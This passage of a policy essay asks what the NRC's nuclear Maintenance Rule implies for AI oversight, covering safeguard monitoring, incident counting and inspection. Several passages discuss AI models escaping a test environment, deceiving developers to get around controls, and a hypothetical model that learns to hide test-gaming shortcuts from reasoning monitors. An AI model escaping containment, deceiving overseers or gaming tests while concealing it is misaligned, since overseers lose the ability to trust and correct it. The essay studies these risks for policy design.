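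Unplanned shutdowns had also been falling before the rule took effect in 1996. In *Learning by Accident*, published that year, David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996) studied reductions in the risk of unplanned outages after the accident at Three Mile Island. These outages are a rough indicator of safety because most begin with a scram, which puts stress on equipment. Some of the later improvement in the 1990s could still be due to the rule, because licensees had been preparing for it since 1991.

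The rule's effects are hard to separate from those of other changes because it applied to every US plant from the same day, which left no plants without it for comparison. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the utilities founded after Three Mile Island, was also evaluating plants and issuing its own maintenance guidelines. From the late 1990s, about half of the country's reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to companies that sold power on competitive markets.

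The sales do allow a comparison, because the other half of the reactors stayed with regulated utilities. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared how safety changed in the two groups, which removes trends that affected all plants alike. She found that the reactors that were sold became safer, with fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and less radiation exposure for workers. The estimates are noisy because such events are rare. Hausman suggests that the new owners improved management and maintenance because every day of shutdown cost them profit. She also cites Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram, who found that the same sales raised generation by 10 percentage points.

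Lei and Tsai (2019) later reexamined emergency shutdowns in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*. They corrected what they saw as problems with the method and data, and found much smaller and less significant effects. If they are right, changes of ownership explain less of the safety record than Hausman thought. That does not make the Maintenance Rule a better explanation, because the rule applied to both groups of plants.

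Lochbaum, a critic of the NRC, called the Maintenance Rule the best thing the agency had done in his nearly 40 years in the field. He valued how monitoring could show whether a broken part was an isolated fault or a sign of a wider problem. His judgement of the rule's design is informed, but he does not try to measure the rule's effect on safety.

### The Reactor Oversight Process and Davis-Besse

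In April 2000 the NRC began to oversee whole plants in a similar way. It merged its inspection and performance assessment programmes into the Reactor Oversight Process, according to an audit by the NRC's inspector general. Licensees report performance indicators, such as the number of unplanned scrams, and the NRC combines these with inspection findings that it grades by risk. It also began to grade violations of the Maintenance Rule under the same system.

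Two years later, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Coolant containing boric acid had leaked from a cracked nozzle and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining, which was not designed to hold pressure, still held back the coolant. The plant stayed shut for two years.

Davis-Besse shows that a failure count can miss serious damage. The lid's function was to contain the coolant, and apart from the small leak it did so until the day workers found the hole. A licensee counting losses of function would have recorded none, and the unplanned scram rate would have looked normal too. Other signs of trouble included rust that kept clogging filters in the containment building's radiation monitors and boric acid that had built up on the lid. An NRC task force concluded in 2002 that the agency, the licensee and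 the industry had all failed to follow up properly on earlier experience with such leaks.

The Maintenance Rule requires licensees to monitor "performance or condition", not just count failures, and the condition of the lid was getting worse for years. The accident therefore had more to do with how the licensee looked for damage than with a gap in the rule's wording. Still, the pilot visits had found a similar weakness in 1995, when licensees assumed that structures were reliable and set criteria that gave no early warning. Inspectors had left the monitoring of structures as an open item at 15 of the first 18 baseline inspections because the industry had not finished its guidance. Those findings mostly concerned buildings, but the same problem arises with any part that wears away slowly and seldom fails.

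Later inspection procedures put more emphasis on the condition of equipment. Under NRC guidance, inspectors should consider whether a licensee tracks trends in key measurements and deals with faults that could disable several items at once. A 2021 NRC procedure allots 74 to 82 hours to seven or eight samples of maintenance at most sites. Its purpose is to supplement the performance indicators with independent oversight. It adds 10 to 20 hours on ageing equipment, but only at plants that have operated for more than 40 years. Davis-Besse, which was about 25 years old in 2002, would not have qualified for the extra hours.

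### Part 53 and the 2026 proposals

The NRC's newest licensing framework, Part 53, became final in March 2026. It gives developers of new reactors an alternative to the older rules, which the agency wrote mainly for large water-cooled plants, and more freedom in how they meet safety requirements. It too is a hybrid, since it still requires records and reports on subjects including staffing, quality assurance, cybersecurity and fitness for duty.

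Existing plants remain under Part 50, where the larger changes may come. In Executive Order 14300, signed in May 2025, President Trump blamed the NRC for slow and costly licensing and directed it to revise its regulations as a whole. The July 2026 proposal could change the Maintenance Rule, or it could change reactor licensing and leave the duty to monitor maintenance as it is.

The rule could become weaker even if its text stays the same. The executive order also directs the NRC to revise the Reactor Oversight Process to reduce unnecessary burdens. Fewer inspection hours would matter more for this rule than for a prescriptive one, because licensees set their own criteria and decide which failures count. In the 1990s, inspectors found the lenient criteria and the missing risk assessments.

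Supporters of the reforms argue that the NRC imposes costs out of proportion to the risks and so holds back new reactors. Critics, including Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, warn that the order undermines the agency's independence and makes a serious accident more likely. Hausman's study otherwise favours market incentives, but it partly supports the critics. She thinks the incentive to avoid shutdowns depends heavily on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant, and that the improvement she found might not last if safety regulation were loosened.

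## What carries over to AI oversight and what does not

Writers on AI policy rarely mention the Maintenance Rule by name, and no well-known proposal for AI oversight uses it as a model. Lessons for AI therefore have to come mainly from the rule itself.

A few works on AI come close to discussing the Maintenance Rule. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI systems that companies use internally, cites the neighbouring regulations on NRC inspections (10 CFR 50.70) and on licensees' reports after plant events (10 CFR 50.73). *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) cites the NRC's enforcement policy and one of its rules on reporting incidents. *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) ranked US federal agencies as possible case studies for AI regulation and placed the NRC at the 98th percentile. The highest-scoring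 NRC regulation was the whole of Part 50, which contains the Maintenance Rule. But the ranking of regulations relies on counting words, such as terms that imply a restriction, so a short rule that leaves most choices to the licensee would not stand out.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the early nuclear age, international security, international institutions, and the relatively new area of domestic safety regulation. Researchers in this last area treat the NRC and the Federal Aviation Administration as possible blueprints. They recommend, for example, a single oversight body with deep technical expertise that monitors AI systems throughout development and use. One of them, Ortega, wants developers to decide in advance which events count as reportable incidents. The nuclear industry's guideline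 did something similar by defining a maintenance-preventable functional failure.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) discusses nuclear regulation only in general terms. It says the NRC began with specific requirements and moved towards principles from the 1990s because the requirements seemed too burdensome and had not prevented accidents such as Three Mile Island. The paper lists "performance-based" as one of several names for principle-based regulation, but notes that some scholars distinguish the two. One of its sample principles, that frontier AI systems (the most capable general-purpose ones) "should be safe and secure", gives an inspector nothing to measure. The Maintenance Rule also contains a broad principle, that goals must be commensurate with safety, but each licensee has to turn it into criteria an inspector can check.

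### Applying the rule's steps to AI

The closest AI counterpart to a diesel generator is a safeguard, not the AI model itself. Examples are a monitor that blocks requests for help in making a biological weapon, and the barrier that keeps a model under test off the internet. With invented numbers, the rule's steps might apply to the monitor like this:

- **Scope:** the developer lists the monitor, and also the logging system that the monitor depends on.
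- **Self-set goals:** the monitor may miss at most 1 in 200 attempted attacks and be offline for at most one hour a month.
- **Monitoring:** staff try new attacks every week and record every miss and outage.
- **Trigger:** the monitor exceeds a limit, or the same kind of attack succeeds twice.
- **Corrective action:** the developer finds the cause, fixes it and tests the repair against variants of the attack.
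- **Inspection:** a regulator checks whether 1 in 200 is strict enough and whether the developer has left any misses out of the count.

Several AI laws and commitments already contain some of these steps. The oldest are safety frameworks, in which a developer states which risks it tests for, what thresholds it sets and what it does when a model reaches them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish one.

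California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires such a framework from developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish the framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state. A violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. The law may not last in its present form, because a federal executive order of December 2025 seeks to override state AI regulation (Koonin, 2026, *Regulating AI Development*).

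The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements for the most capable models. Signatories decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, report their assessments to the European Commission's AI Office and keep monitoring their models after release. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine developers under the Act.

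Six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They later agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to set minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. One aim of the controls is that "models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

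| Step | Safety frameworks | SB 53 | EU code | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Chosen by the developer | Large developers and models above a computing threshold | Models with "systemic risk" | Six companies |
| Self-set goals | Yes | Yes, and public | Yes, and reported to the AI Office | Internal standards due in January 2027 |
| Monitoring | Mainly tests of what a model can do | Yearly review of the framework, plus regular summaries of risk from internal use | Before and after release | Internal team |
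| Trigger | The developer's thresholds | The developer's thresholds | The developer's risk tiers | None in the dated commitments |
| Corrective action | Chosen by the developer | Whatever the framework promises | Reduce the risk, or restrict or withdraw the model | None in the dated commitments |
| Inspection | Outside tests, if the developer wants them | No routine inspection | The Commission can demand information and evaluate models | Auditor hired by the company |

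The EU code comes closest to the full cycle but lacks routine inspection, the step in which the NRC found lenient criteria and missing risk assessments. Under SB 53, a developer breaks the law if it ignores its own framework, much as a licensee breaches the Maintenance Rule by ignoring a missed goal. But SB 53 doesn't require the thresholds to be strict enough for safety, so a developer could comply by setting thresholds that its models will never reach. The accord provides for an outside auditor, but the auditor will have little to audit against until the companies write their standards. In October the White House task force also told developers to report incidents, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

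All four arrangements also focus more on models than on maintaining safeguards. An article in Fortune (2026) makes the related criticism that AI regulation, including the EU's AI Act, depends mostly on tests before release, even where it requires monitoring afterwards. Paragraph (a)(4) of the Maintenance Rule, the duty to assess risk before taking equipment out of service, is the hardest part of the rule to find in AI oversight. An AI developer faces a similar decision when it replaces a monitor in the same week that it gives a model access to new tools. The EU code covers some of these cases, because a developer must update its assessment if it has reason to think its justification for accepting the risk no longer holds.

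### Catastrophes are too rare to count

An obvious objection to judging AI safety by results is that the results that matter most may never have happened. A clean record is weak evidence about rare events. If each trial has the same chance of failure, *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that the record allows at 95 per cent confidence:

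*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 100 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could therefore still be as high as about 3 per cent. In the invented example, the monitor would have to catch about 600 attacks in a row for the developer to be confident that it meets its limit of 1 miss in 200. Showing that a failure happens less than once in a million trials would take about three million trials without one.

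The nuclear industry has the same problem. To show from experience alone that core damage happens fewer than 4 times in 100,000 reactor-years, a fleet of 100 reactors would have to run for 750 years without an accident. The Maintenance Rule avoids the problem by counting smaller, more frequent failures, such as a generator that does not start. AI developers could count failed safeguards in the same way. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI models had escaped an isolated test environment. Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* calls this the first publicly known case of its kind. A regulator could count such escapes and near-escapes.

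SB 53 mostly counts the harm that follows a failure. Its definition of a critical safety incident covers theft of a model, or loss of control over it, only if someone dies or is injured. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without death or injury, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An escape that hurt nobody might not qualify. A rule closer to the NRC's would count the failure of the barrier whether or not it led to harm.

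AI developers can test a safeguard thousands of times a day, while a plant might start a generator 25 times a year. But the 3/*n* bound holds only for independent trials, and many AI tests resemble each other. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests without a failure, but the tests cover only 50 kinds of situation and the model always behaves the same way within each kind. The developer then has only 50 independent trials, so the bound on the failure rate is about 6 per cent instead of 0.03 per cent. Even the lower figure would allow up to 300 failures a day in a system that handled a million similar tasks. Old records also lose value faster for AI, because a developer may replace a model within months, while a generator can serve for decades.

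Counting small failures therefore answers only part of the objection. Nuclear licensees and inspectors can use a probabilistic risk assessment to judge how much a generator's failures add to the risk of core damage, but AI has no accepted equivalent. Nobody can calculate how much one escape a year from a test environment adds to the chance of a catastrophe, so a regulator would have little basis for telling a developer that its limit on escapes was too high. Even without a risk model, the regulator could still require the developer to find the cause of each escape and could treat a repeat as a sign that the repair had failed.

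### Measures can mislead

A developer may also improve a measure without improving safety. Suppose a developer reads a model's written reasoning to find out when it takes shortcuts, such as making a test pass without fixing the program. If the developer then penalises every shortcut the model mentions, the model may learn to keep taking shortcuts without mentioning them. In a hypothetical case, admitted shortcuts might fall from 30 to 10 per cent of tasks while hidden ones rose from 10 to 35 per cent. A count of admitted shortcuts would show a large improvement, although the total had risen from 40 to 45 per cent.

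The Maintenance Rule faced a milder form of this problem. Some licensees were reluctant to use (a)(1) status, and the NRC tried to overcome this by promising not to penalise it. An AI developer could likewise decide not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. But the AI problem is harder because training can change a model so that it still misbehaves but no longer reveals it. A licensee can misreport a generator's failures, but the generator does not change in response to the count. An AI developer would need to keep some measures out of training entirely, and an inspector would need to check that it had done so.

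Whether a monitor meets its limit also depends on how the developer defines success. Suppose the monitor in the earlier example misses 1 in 250 attacks when staff try each attack once. When they try ten slightly different wordings of each attack, at least one wording gets through for 1 attack in 50. The monitor meets its limit of 1 in 200 if the developer counts single tries, but fails if it must block all ten wordings.

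NRC inspectors found failure limits that did not account for how often the plant used the equipment. For AI, guidance could prescribe how many times to repeat a test, how much to vary it and which failures to count, while letting the developer choose its safeguards. This would also limit the developer's freedom to define failure in a flattering way. The NRC at first left that definition largely to licensees.

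### The NRC started with prescription

Schuett and colleagues recommend regulating AI in the opposite order from the NRC, starting with broad principles and close oversight of developers, then adding specific rules as good practices emerge. Their reasons are that AI risks are changing quickly, many safety practices are new, and developers know more than regulators do. They acknowledge that the first nuclear regulators, by contrast, had more relevant expertise than the industry because nuclear technology came from the US military.

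The Maintenance Rule is a weaker precedent for AI because the NRC already had decades of operating data and a large body of prescriptive rules when it adopted the rule in 1991. Those prescriptive rules stayed in force. If a licensee set a lenient goal for a generator, technical specifications still limited how long the generator could be out of service. Most AI developers face no comparable rules, so a lenient goal could be the only standard a safeguard has to meet.

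However, the Maintenance Rule itself developed partly in the order that Schuett and colleagues recommend. It began in 1991 as a few general duties, and by 1999 the industry and the NRC had added detailed guidance and a compulsory risk assessment before maintenance. Regulators learned which details to specify by watching how licensees used their freedom. This history shows that a regulator can start with a general duty and make it more specific within a decade, though it doesn't show that the approach would work without older rules already in place.

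Schuett and colleagues also assume that a regulator can judge a company's safety practices more easily than it can specify them. The NRC's experience only partly supports this. Its inspectors did find weak criteria, but they needed special training, a PRA expert on each team and a risk model of each plant. Because such judgments take expertise, Schuett and colleagues urge governments to build it quickly, and they accept that a more rule-heavy approach might be better if their assumptions are wrong. They also think some requirements can already be specific, such as the categories of information developers must report. Fixed rules on records and incident reports would give an AI regulator some of the same kinds of data the NRC already had in 1991.

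### Verification and continuous supervision

Koonin, a physicist at the Hoover Institution, doubts that governments can verify much about AI development. Nuclear weapons programmes need large facilities and rare materials that inspectors can find, but AI models are files that someone can copy in seconds, and an outsider can't tell a training run on rented computers from weather forecasting. Koonin also questions whether regulators would have enough leverage. Banks submit to examiners because they need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, but an AI company that disliked supervision could move abroad or release its models openly.

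A nuclear plant is even easier to hold to account than a bank, since it needs a licence and cannot move. An AI version of the Maintenance Rule would therefore cover fewer of the sources of danger than the original does. But much of Koonin's argument is about controlling AI development worldwide, and the Maintenance Rule was never meant to do that for reactors. He thinks bank-style supervision has "genuine merit" within one country. He would require developers to keep records of capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and give a government body confidential access to them. The body would stay in regular contact with developers and could require them to reduce risks before a crisis.

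The case for continuous supervision is stronger for AI than for pumps and generators because AI's risks can change between inspections. Stix and colleagues expect developers to use their most advanced systems internally first, and perhaps never to release some of them. An inspector who arrives only when a product launches would miss those systems. The NRC combines periodic inspections with resident inspectors who work at the plants, and Schuett and colleagues suggest that some AI regulators might also work permanently in developers' offices. The small number of leading developers makes this affordable. In 2014, the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people supervising each of the eight largest US bank holding companies.

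Inspectors in close contact with a company may come to share its point of view or hope to work there later, and a rule that relies on their judgement gives them more room to be lenient. Koonin also warns that record-keeping can decay into "compliance theater". NRC inspectors could partly guard against this by comparing a licensee's list of equipment with the plant's safety analysis, and its failure counts with the operating record. An inspector at an AI developer would need similar access to raw test results and system logs, and the ability to rerun some tests. Without that access, the inspector could check whether the developer had followed its own procedures but not whether its safeguards worked.
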